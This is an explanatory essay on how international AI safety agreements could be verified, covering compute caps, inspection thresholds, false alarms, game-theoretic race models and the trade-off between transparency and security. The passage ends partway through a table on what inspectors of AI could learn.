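# Verifying international AI safety standards: what it would take, and how secrecy and competition get in the way

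## What an international AI safety standard would ask states to prove

An international AI safety standard is a rule, shared by several states, on how companies and governments develop, test, secure or deploy artificial intelligence. Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is following the rule. States tend to want verification before they give up anything they value. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after negotiators had worked out how to verify it, which took decades.

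Governments now discuss AI risk, but as of early December 2026 no agreement between them includes a way of checking compliance. The United States and China agreed in September to open a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

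### Models, chips and data centres

Developers make an AI model out of data, algorithms and compute. The data is the text, images and other material the model learns from, and the algorithms are the code that turns it into a working system. Compute is processing power, which engineers count in chips, chip-hours or total arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training is a very long calculation that sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers. Fine-tuning adjusts those numbers afterwards to shape how the model behaves. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question or do a job. Training used to take most of the compute, but "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have moved much of the calculation to inference.

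Nearly all of this happens on AI chips, specialised processors that operators connect into clusters and house in data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, counts a project as large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. It adds that leading projects were close to using hundreds of thousands by early 2025.

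Most verification proposals start from the chips because they are harder to move and hide than algorithms. A person can carry an algorithm out of a building on a small drive or in their head, while ten thousand chips need a building with a heavy power supply and cooling. But the same chips can be used for almost anything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes computing power as much more dual-use than the fissile material in nuclear weapons, so finding a cluster does little to establish what its owner does with it.

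The United States and China matter most because they are the main rivals in advanced AI, and neither wants to hold back alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest reading their whole report as an account of how these two governments would check each other. A treaty between them would also need the cooperation of other countries that host relevant chips and rent out computing services, as the Canadian AI researcher Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*.

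### Four kinds of rule

An inspector cannot measure whether a state has followed a rule like "develop AI responsibly." *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other authors, treats turning a governance goal into a concrete, checkable claim as a separate task. The table does this for one invented rule of each main kind.

| Kind of rule | Example | A claim that a verifier could check |
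|---|---|---|
| Limit on compute or on certain training | No training run above 10^26 operations | No model that this operator trained during the year took more than 10^26 operations, counting every chip it owns or rents |
| Required safety test | Developers test each leading model for help with biological weapons before release | This exact model scored below an agreed level on an agreed test, and it is the model that users now reach |
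| Security of model weights | Developers protect the most capable models from theft | Every copy of these weights is encrypted, and only chips in two named data centres can decrypt them |
| Condition on deployment | Large public services screen out dangerous requests | Every request that reached this model last month passed through the agreed filter |

The operator here is the company or state body that runs the chips, and the verifier is the state, agency or inspector that checks.

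A compute limit is the easiest rule to turn into something a state can prove, because the compute used in training follows from the model's design and the quantity of data. For a rule that requires testing, the verifier needs to know that the developer submitted the right model and that the test measures the danger it is meant to measure. Under a rule on securing model weights, a state would have to show that nobody has copied them. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, and Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a piece of data. Baker and colleagues leave the general cybersecurity of AI companies outside the scope of their methods, although they think some of those methods would help. Conditions on deployment would have to cover every copy of the model, since a filter on the public service does not affect a second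 copy running elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues show how a verifier could check a halt on developing and deploying a risky model. The verifier would look for a new model with higher performance and a suspect training history, which would point to further development, or for new output from the risky model, which would point to further deployment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* offers a simpler claim to check, that a given set of chips is doing only inference and no training. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) wants companies to report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and outside customers, and auditors to confirm the figures. Lifland sees this as a first step towards pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety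 work can keep up. Lifland thinks even a rule that never mentions compute, such as a delay before a company uses a new model internally, would need this kind of accounting, because the obvious way to cheat is to break the rule on unmonitored chips.

### Three questions behind every check

For any of these rules, a verifier has to establish whether operators have declared all the relevant chips, whether the declared workloads are the ones that ran, and whether those workloads obey the rule. A declaration is an operator's statement of which chips it has and what they are doing. A workload is a job that runs on the chips, such as training a model or answering users.

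Declarations alone would prove little. The European Union, the United States and China already have measures under which developers document and report on their own systems, but *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, warns that such self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

The cap on training runs above 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) uses the same number that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set as a threshold for reporting. If a chip can do 10^15 operations a second at its peak and a training job keeps it at 40 percent of that, one run at the cap takes about 69 million chip-hours. That is 29 days on a cluster of 100,000 such chips, or a little over nine months on 10,000.

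**Has the state declared all the relevant chips?** A state that declares 100,000 chips and keeps another 10,000 in a disused factory could break the cap within the year, even if everything it said about the declared chips were true. A few hundred hidden chips would be a much smaller worry, because they would need decades to do the same. The verifier therefore only has to find collections of chips large enough to break the cap quickly, but those collections could be spread across many sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread a large training run over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. In that case, the verifier would also have to look for small sites.

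**Is the declared workload what really ran?** The 100,000 declared chips provide 876 million chip-hours in a year, and a forbidden run needs about 8 percent of them. An operator could therefore report that its chips spent the year answering customers, be right about more than nine-tenths of the chip-hours, and still have trained a model over the cap. It could hide the training job by describing it falsely or by leaving it out of the declaration. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate subgoals, so they have four subgoals where this account has three questions. Once the verifier has confirmed what 95 percent of the chip-hours were used for, the remaining 5 percent are too few for a run at the cap.

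**Does the workload obey the rule?** This can be hard to determine even when the operator is honest. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of text, or token, so a model with a trillion parameters reaches a cap of 10^26 operations at roughly 17 trillion tokens. A verifier can calculate this from an accurate declaration, but it may be unclear which operations to count together. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and later uses 4 × 10^25 for further training of the same model, each job is under the cap, but together they exceed it by 20 percent. The same problem arises if three companies each train part of a model, or if a thousand small jobs turn out to be pieces of one large one. The treaty text has to settle these cases beforehand, because no instrument can determine which operations should count together.

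Baker and colleagues reason that a rational violator will cheat where detection is least likely, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest check. Excellent records from declared data centres are of little use if nobody looks for undeclared ones. They also note that a state might do half of a forbidden run on hidden chips and disguise the other half as customer traffic, staying under the limit of each check. They therefore propose a buffer. With a cap of 10^26, each check would have to catch anything above about half that.

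Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also find that most of the technical methods need years of research, though they put more weight on letting inspectors into the data centres instead. The disagreement is partly a political one about how much access a rival would ever grant.

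### Little compute does not mean little danger

Even perfect verification of the cap would show only that no model took more than 10^26 operations to train, not whether those models are safe.

Compute serves as a proxy for risk because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. The proxy becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, because a developer can then get the same capability from fewer operations and stay within the limit. Inference weakens it further because, as Daley observes, running a reasoning model for longer on a problem can add new capabilities without any new training run. A small model trained on dangerous biological data could also do more harm than a large one trained to translate contracts.

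Claims about compute and claims about safety also require different kinds of evidence. A verifier can check a claim about compute against physical evidence such as chips, electricity and hours, whereas a claim that a model is safe concerns how it would behave in situations nobody has tried yet. Scher and Thiergart warn that even if engineers could guarantee that the right model had gone through the right test, the science of testing is too young to establish many of the properties that matter. Baker and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a state has perfect tests but cannot run them confidentially on a rival's model, or does not know that the model exists.

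Both claims are hard to prove because they are negative. A government can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it has no hidden cluster, or that its model has no dangerous ability, it can only gather evidence until the alternative looks unlikely. Harack and colleagues think the problem is somewhat easier for compute because the number of chips is finite, so each chip-hour the verifier accounts for leaves less room for cheating. A tester cannot work through dangerous behaviours in the same way, because there is no fixed number of them.

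Daley defends a compute cap as a near-term target because a large training run is a fairly visible industrial event and can produce evidence before the model is finished, whereas a safety test usually has to wait for a model to test. This is the best argument for a cap, even though a cap is a crude measure.

### Missed violations, false alarms and time

No verifier will be certain, so an agreement has to specify how much error is acceptable. A verifier can miss a violation, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging or accusing an operator that kept the rule. With the same instruments, a verifier that reacts to fainter signs will miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms.

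If a verifier reviews 200 data centres every month and wrongly flags 1 percent of the compliant ones, it will raise about 24 false alarms a year between two governments that already distrust each other. Treating each one as a breach would wreck the agreement, but ignoring them would make it easier for a real violator to escape notice. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and finally a temporary pause of the cluster or a partial penalty.

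Timely detection means finding a breach while the other side can still do something about it. On the figures above, 100,000 chips finish the forbidden run in 29 days, so an annual inspection could come eleven months too late. By then the developer may have copied the weights to many places. Daley concludes that a system that finds a prohibited run only at that stage supplies information but no warning. Nuclear inspectors use a similar idea, breakout time, which is roughly how long a state would need to build a weapon. It helps determine how often they must inspect. For AI, the interval depends on the size of the cluster and shortens as chips improve.

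For the 10^26 cap, negotiators would have to agree on the smallest undeclared run the system must catch, the probability of catching it, and the number of days allowed to do so. Engineers can say how well a given instrument performs on each of these measures. Governments have to decide how much remaining risk is tolerable, as Daley argues from the history of nuclear test bans, and an opponent of the treaty can always ask for the risk to be a little lower.

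## Formal models of a race: when rivals cut safety to win

How much undetected cheating a treaty can tolerate depends partly on what a cheater could gain. Researchers have studied this with simple mathematical models of races in which competitors can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Many later models extend or dispute the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

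### The basic race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level, which is how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If the winner chose 0.6, its AI has a 60 percent chance of succeeding and a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

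A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team does not care who builds the AI if e is 0, and thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by going below s − D. By going just below, it wins and can expect a payoff of about s − D. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s, which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what a rival's success is worth to it. Overtaking therefore pays when

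s − D > (1 − e)s, or more simply, s > D/e.

The leader can afford a safety level of D/e and no more, unless D/e is above 1, in which case it can afford complete safety:

leader's safety = min(1, D/e).

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If e drops to 0.5 and the lead stays the same, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 percent. If the leader in this milder race chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would then have an expected value of about 0.5 for the follower, compared with 0.4 for losing. When the leader chooses 0.6, winning and losing are both worth 0.3 to the follower, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

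Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also derive it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, as the extreme case of a more general model. They add that the follower's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, which makes the follower's safety 0.3 in the milder race. That is just low enough to cancel the leader's advantage, so the leader would lose if it took any more precautions. Neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, so the two choices form a Nash equilibrium.

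The leader wins this race, as it would if both sides chose complete safety. At e = 0.5, complete safety on both sides would raise the leader's payoff from 0.6 to 1 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.5, so both would gain from an agreement. But the follower would be tempted to break it, because cutting its safety to just under 0.7 would let it win and raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.7.

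At e = 1 the follower has no reason to sign without some other reward, because losing is worth nothing to it however careful the leader is. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper by Stafford and Trager named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return.

### Enmity, the number of teams and what they know

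To calculate the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all precautions, so when µ is large, capability matters more than skipping precautions. The table applies their formulas with µ = 1.5.

| Risk of disaster | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
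|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Greater enmity raises the risk in every column. Adding teams also raises it here, partly because the average capability gap between the best two teams shrinks, from 0.5 with two teams to 0.25 with five. But when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, adding teams can lower the risk. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

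Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their positions. Each team then judges a small cut in safety using its average chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by x if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), which is 0.75 for two teams at full enmity.

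Governments know at least roughly what their own laboratories can do, so the relevant comparison for them is between the last two columns. There, learning the rival's capability has a small effect on the risk, adding two percentage points for two bitter enemies and removing three for milder ones. The effect is much larger when capability counts for more. With µ = 4 and e = 1, revealing the rival's capability raises the risk from 8 percent to 23 percent. When capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will cut safety if they find themselves close together, whereas when capabilities are private, a risky winner emerges only if both teams are weak.

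### When a small lead does not settle the race

In this model the higher score always wins, even if the margin is a thousandth of a point. Research is less predictable than that, and Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. They call capability minus safety a state's performance, k, and give state 1 a probability of winning of

exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)].

The number m measures how decisive a performance lead is. If m is 1, a lead of 0.3 wins about 57 percent of the time. If m is 10, the same lead wins 95 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

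Whether openness helps depends largely on the race's decisiveness (m), meaning how reliably a lead wins. States that learn about each other's capability may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. In the authors' main example, with high enmity (0.9) and µ = 1.44, the danger from close races outweighs the benefit once m is above about 6, where a lead of 0.3 wins roughly 86 percent of the time. Below that, public information is safer than private. The authors expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. They acknowledge that m is difficult to quantify, so the model cannot show whether openness between the United States and China would be safe now.

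Their historical cases give limited support. They attribute the American missile build-up of the late 1950s to secrecy, which let the US Air Force believe the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' 4. But by 1965 they had more than 1,000, so most of the build-up came after they knew of the mistake. The space race fits better. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed publicly that the Soviet Union was a close rival, President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite programme new priority, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

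Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's system can cause one too, both sides take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions while part of the benefit depends on what the other does. This seems closer to the current state of AI, where several developers run powerful models at once.

### Capability and compliance

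A treaty verifier mainly needs to know whether a rival is keeping the agreed precautions, rather than how far ahead it is. The race model has no inspector, but adding one is simple. Suppose both sides agree to a minimum safety level of 0.4 and each can be sure the other will keep to it. A leader who is 0.3 ahead can then choose a safety level of 0.7, because the follower would have to go below 0.4 to overtake. At full enmity, this cuts the risk of disaster from 70 percent to 30 percent, even though neither side learns anything new about the other's capability.

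The agreed minimum matters most when the race is close. With a lead of 0.05 and full enmity, the leader's safety would be 0.05 without the agreement and 0.45 with it. Revealing capability and revealing compliance can therefore have opposite effects. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut safety, and learning that the rival is keeping to the minimum removes much of that reason.

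*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) seems at first to contradict this, because revealing capability helps in its model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, it exposes both firms to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means that both firms advance at speed g. At intermediate levels of risk, each firm keeps pacing because it expects the other to start racing if it doesn't.

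That threat weakens when firms can hide their newest models. If a model stays internal for a time L before release, a firm that secretly races builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices. With g at 0.5 and a delay of six months, the lead is three months of development at full speed. When the risk is low, firms do not pace at all, however quickly they learn about each other; when it is moderate, they can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough; and when it is high enough, they can pace despite long delays. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a company, could shorten the delay.

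Capability information helps here because the firms are limiting how fast their capabilities grow, so a jump in capability is a violation. The firms can also respond to what they learn, whereas in the one-round race, a team that discovers a close rival can only decide how much safety to give up.

A cap on training compute resembles the pacing model, but the records that show whether a state obeyed the cap also show how much computing power it has and how it uses it. A verifier who reports only that every training run stayed below 10^26 operations reveals less about who is ahead than one who publishes the size of each run. The race models imply that the less detailed report is safer when the rivals are closely matched and hostile.

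Even information about compliance does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop development but never restart it. If news of a stop travels slowly, the firms may never stop. Faster news makes it possible for them to stop together, but it also reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. When each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational rather than a type that never stops, faster detection can at first make an agreement to stop early collapse, and even faster detection can then restore it. This problem should be less severe under an agreement that lets states resume development if the other side cheats, since the side that stopped first would lose less.

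### Doubts about the prize and the price of safety

All this assumes that winning is worth a great deal. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, point out that being first is not always an advantage. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and know more about the market and the regulations. They add that AI development may have no finish line, in which case companies compete to stay ahead rather than to win a final prize. This weakens but does not remove the incentive to cut safety, since a company with a close rival still gains from speed.

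The original model also assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing. At e = 1, the highest enmity Armstrong and colleagues consider, both are worth 0. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat a catastrophe as much worse than a defeat. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on expert surveys.

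A simplified calculation shows when a state should pause rather than race. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −C. If two evenly matched states both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to come first but has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. This is less than 0.5 when C exceeds about 2.3. A government should therefore pause if it believes the other will too and considers a catastrophe more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good.

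Roussel and colleagues find that racing is still the only stable outcome in part of their model, especially when the two states are nearly level. In another part, both prefer a mutual pause but each fears that the other will race. Verification could help to solve this problem of trust. In a third, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up, and verification alone would only confirm that the laggard is racing. The outcome depends on how damaging the governments believe a catastrophe would be, so agreement between scientists would help only if leaders shared it.

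Some accounts of the race leave the cost of a disaster out of the mathematics. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for example, describes the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down for safety can only lose security. The conclusion that states will cut safety to the minimum follows from this formula, but it is weak evidence of how governments would act if they fear a disaster as much as a defeat.

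The models also treat every precaution as a loss of speed. Askell and colleagues make the weaker assumption that safety work adds some speed, but less than other spending would. Some safety work also pays for itself if customers prefer reliable products or courts make companies pay for harm. In the race model, safety that doesn't slow development has the same effect as a verified minimum. If the first 0.4 of safety caused no delay, a leader 0.3 ahead could again choose 0.7. Askell and colleagues explain in a similar way why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not usually abandon testing. They argue that regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum level of safety that is profitable, but doubt that these pressures are strong enough yet in AI, where customers cannot easily judge how safe a system is.

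### Races with many rounds

In a single round, no developer can respond to a rival who cheats. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which developers earn something each round and also compete for a final prize. Unsafe developers work s times as fast, but they have a probability of up to p, depending on how often they skip precautions, of losing everything they have earned. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. The paper uses evolutionary game theory to study which behaviour spreads when developers imitate those who do well instead of calculating an equilibrium.

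When the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe developers do worse than two safe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, developers would be better off if all were safe, yet unsafe behaviour takes over. Adding developers who copy their opponents does not help, because an unsafe opponent's early lead has decided the race by the time they react. More competitors widen this range.

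In a long race, regular earnings matter more than the final prize, and safe and reciprocating developers usually prevail. Han and colleagues' results therefore support a hopeful view of the race only if no single prize is big enough to end it. If governments believe that the first to build some very advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage, the short-race case applies, even if building it takes many years.

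The model also suggests that regulation can go too far. Below the 33 percent threshold in the short race, developers earn more on average by taking the risk, and a later overview of this work, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), reports that penalising all unsafe behaviour can then hold back useful innovation. But this measure of welfare counts only the developers' gains and losses, so a one-in-five risk of disaster might be acceptable to them and still be intolerable to the other people it would harm.

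Real players may not behave as formal models assume. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with leading AI language models in a repeated race, where an unsafe move gains 1.5 steps and a safe one gains 1. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and players who make unsafe moves risk losing everything at the end. People's choices varied more than those of the AI models, which tended towards extreme strategies.

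Askell and colleagues think that one-round games make people too pessimistic, because in a longer relationship companies can build trust early and retaliate later. They set out when cooperation is rational. If p is now the probability that the other side cooperates, a company should cooperate when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Here a is the payoff when both cooperate, b the payoff for cooperating alone, c the payoff for exploiting a cooperative rival, and d the payoff when neither cooperates. If a is 3, b is 0, c is 4 and d is 1, the left side is 3p and the right side is 3p + 1, so no amount of trust makes cooperation worthwhile. If c falls from 4 to 2, the right side becomes p + 1, and cooperation is rational whenever p is above 50 percent.

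Verification can change both parts of this calculation. It gives each side more reason to believe the other will cooperate, and it leaves a cheat less time to benefit before the other side responds. However, Askell and colleagues concede that their formula assumes companies understand each other's actions perfectly. In practice, a company may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement, which leaves it unsure when to retaliate.

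## Formal models of secrecy: when inspection costs too much

Inspection deters a government from cheating only if the government expects to be caught often enough, and early enough, that cheating isn't worth the risk. Game theorists began serious work on this problem in the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of inspection. Their models show how much detection a treaty needs. Later work examines what a state must reveal to make that detection possible.

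### How much detection is enough

Suppose a state gets 0 if it keeps a treaty, gains g if it cheats unnoticed, and loses L if the verifier catches it. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p) × g − p × L on average. Complying is at least as good when

p ≥ g/(g + L).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition in terms of the chance that an inspector misses a violation.

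If cheating gains g = 1 when undetected and loses L = 3 when caught, a 25 percent chance of detection is enough, because the cheat gains 1 three times out of four and loses 3 the fourth time, which averages to zero. If g is 9 and L is 1, the verifier needs a 90 percent chance of detection. At 80 percent, cheating would still make an average profit of 1.

A decisive prize raises the threshold by making g larger and probably also by making L smaller, since a state with a lasting lead has less to fear from sanctions. With L at 1, raising g from 9 to 99 raises the threshold from 90 to 99 percent, so the verifier can miss only one violation in a hundred instead of one in ten.

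Penalties can make up for weak detection if someone has the power to impose them. Avenhaus calculates that a city should check a share of its bus and train passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. If the fine is twenty times the fare, checking 5 percent is enough. But no court can impose a comparable fine on a great power for breaking a treaty.

False alarms also raise the threshold, because they make compliance less rewarding. If a compliant state faces a false alarm with probability α, and a false alarm reduces its payoff by f, the condition becomes p ≥ (g + αf)/(g + L). With g = 1, L = 3, f = 1 and α = 0.2, the probability of detection must be at least 30 percent, up from 25 percent without false alarms.

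False alarms also give the inspector a reason not to inspect. In Avenhaus's model, an inspector who expects the state to comply would rather skip the inspection than risk a false alarm, which gives the state a reason to cheat. The inspector can avoid this by publicly committing in advance to inspect and to accept a certain rate of false alarms. This is an argument for writing inspections into the treaty instead of leaving governments to request them when suspicious.

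### Catching a cheat in time

SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, concluded from almost 40 years of arms control that timely detection of militarily significant violations is the only workable standard of verification. Avenhaus models how the timing of detection affects deterrence. In the model, a state that cheats gains steadily until an inspector finds the violation, and a thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds it. Without an earlier inspection, the penalty must exceed a full year's gain to deter the state. One reliable inspection in the middle of the year cuts the necessary penalty to half a year's gain, since no violation can then go undetected for more than six months. If that inspection misses half of all violations, its best date changes and the necessary penalty rises to two-thirds of a year's gain.

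Surprise helps as well. If the inspector chooses the date at random and the state cannot tell when the inspection has happened, a penalty of about 37 percent of a year's gain is enough. A state would notice inspectors in its data centre, but it might not know when they read a remote sensor.

A steady gain is a poor description of a race in which a cheat could take a lasting lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, one of them six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. The time available is the response window, w. If the monitoring system would produce m findings a month on average, the probability of catching the cheat within the window is

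1 − e^(−mw).

Halving the window therefore means doubling the monitoring to keep the same chance of detection.

In Gan's main example, a country gains 0.7 from a successful secret advance and loses 1.5 if it is detected, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent. With a window of 12 months, a monitoring system can meet that threshold even if it takes 31 months on average to detect a violation. This would deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Holding the chance of success to 5 percent would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, far more than either country in the example would pay for.

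A secret project also needs less time to catch up the later in the pause it starts, because both countries keep adding chips even though neither improves its AI. After 24 months, the follower needs only 5.7 months to catch up instead of 12, and deterring it takes roughly twice as much monitoring. From about month 19, the monitoring needed costs more than cooperation is worth. If the leader needs a month to restart its own programme, this happens from about month 15.

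Closely matched rivals have even less time. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it starts out able to catch up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's main monitoring price no pause is possible. Gan chose the values for illustration, so the exact number of months means little. But the race models suggested that an agreed minimum of safety matters most when rivals are close, and in Gan's model close rivals are also the hardest to verify.

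### When access reveals too much

Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets it might expose. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) treat inspection budgets as negligible compared with the cost of weapons or war, and examine what inspectors learn besides whether a state is complying. Access sufficient to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem they call the transparency-security trade-off.

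In their model, one state can secretly invest in new weapons. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. A second state monitors the first and can respond by arming or attacking. The first state decides whether to admit monitors. Admitting them raises τ, the chance that the second state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and may also improve the second state's prospects in a war or an arms race.

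A deal has to meet a transparency requirement, meaning that the state that could arm must do better by complying. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, this requires

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

S is the total value that the deal creates by avoiding conflict or an arms race. It is the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward and take away as a punishment. The term in brackets is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the new weapons appear or because the monitors notice the attempt first. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than under punishment. If S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the monitors must detect 22 percent of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 20 percent, they must detect 63 percent. The need for more detection as success becomes more likely is a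 problem for AI, where a violator could finish a forbidden training run in weeks.

The deal must also meet a security requirement. The monitoring state could use what it has learned to attack or to arm more effectively, while the other state could expel the inspectors and arm openly. If these two options are together worth more than the deal's total benefits, no division of those benefits will keep both states in the deal.

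The two requirements set a minimum and a maximum level of access. To see how they can conflict, return to the simple inspection game and let *a* be the share of a state's sites and records that it opens. Suppose satellites and spies catch 20 percent of violations without any access, and full access catches them all, so that

p = 0.2 + 0.8a.

Suppose also that, at access level a, the inspecting government gains 10a from the secrets it learns, and that it would abandon the deal for any gain above 6. The deal then holds only if access is at most 60 percent.

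A deal is possible only if the least access that would deter cheating is no more than the most access that would be safe, which here is 60 percent. With g at 1 and L at 3, the verifier needs p to be at least 25 percent, which takes about 6 percent access, so any level between 6 and 60 percent works. With g at 9 and L at 1, p has to be at least 90 percent, which takes 87.5 percent access, so no deal is possible.

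Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection exposes nothing of military value, some level of access will always deter cheating, however valuable the forbidden weapon, because the state can open more sites until cheating is no longer worthwhile. A large temptation to cheat therefore rules out a deal only when inspectors would also learn things that a rival could use.

Better outside surveillance can make the deal in the example workable. If satellites and spies caught 80 percent of violations, the verifier would need only 50 percent access to reach 90 percent detection, below the 60 percent limit. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor who reports only whether a state is complying. That works only if both sides believe the monitor will report violations honestly and keep the other side's spies out.

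In the model, an innocent state also has a reason to refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain in their mathematical appendix that a state without a deal stays closed to protect its position in a possible conflict, even when everyone already knows that it is arming. They give a similar explanation for Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors before the 2003 war. A government's refusal to open its AI data centres to inspectors would therefore not prove that it was cheating.

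The theory is harder to apply in advance than in hindsight. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was from what officials wrote at the time. Negotiators working on AI would have to estimate how much each increase in access would improve detection and what it would reveal, and nobody has measured either.

### What inspectors of AI could learn

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when a forbidden activity is quick, resembles civilian work or takes place beside other secrets. AI training can meet all three conditions. Inspection should still be less threatening than at a weapons factory, because private companies own many of the large data centres. But Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work.

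States that want to restrain military competition also risk limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology, a dilemma that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*.

| What inspectors might learn | What a rival could do with it | Main reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model and remove its safeguards | Safety and advantage |
| Training methods | Build a similar model with fewer chips | Mostly advantage |
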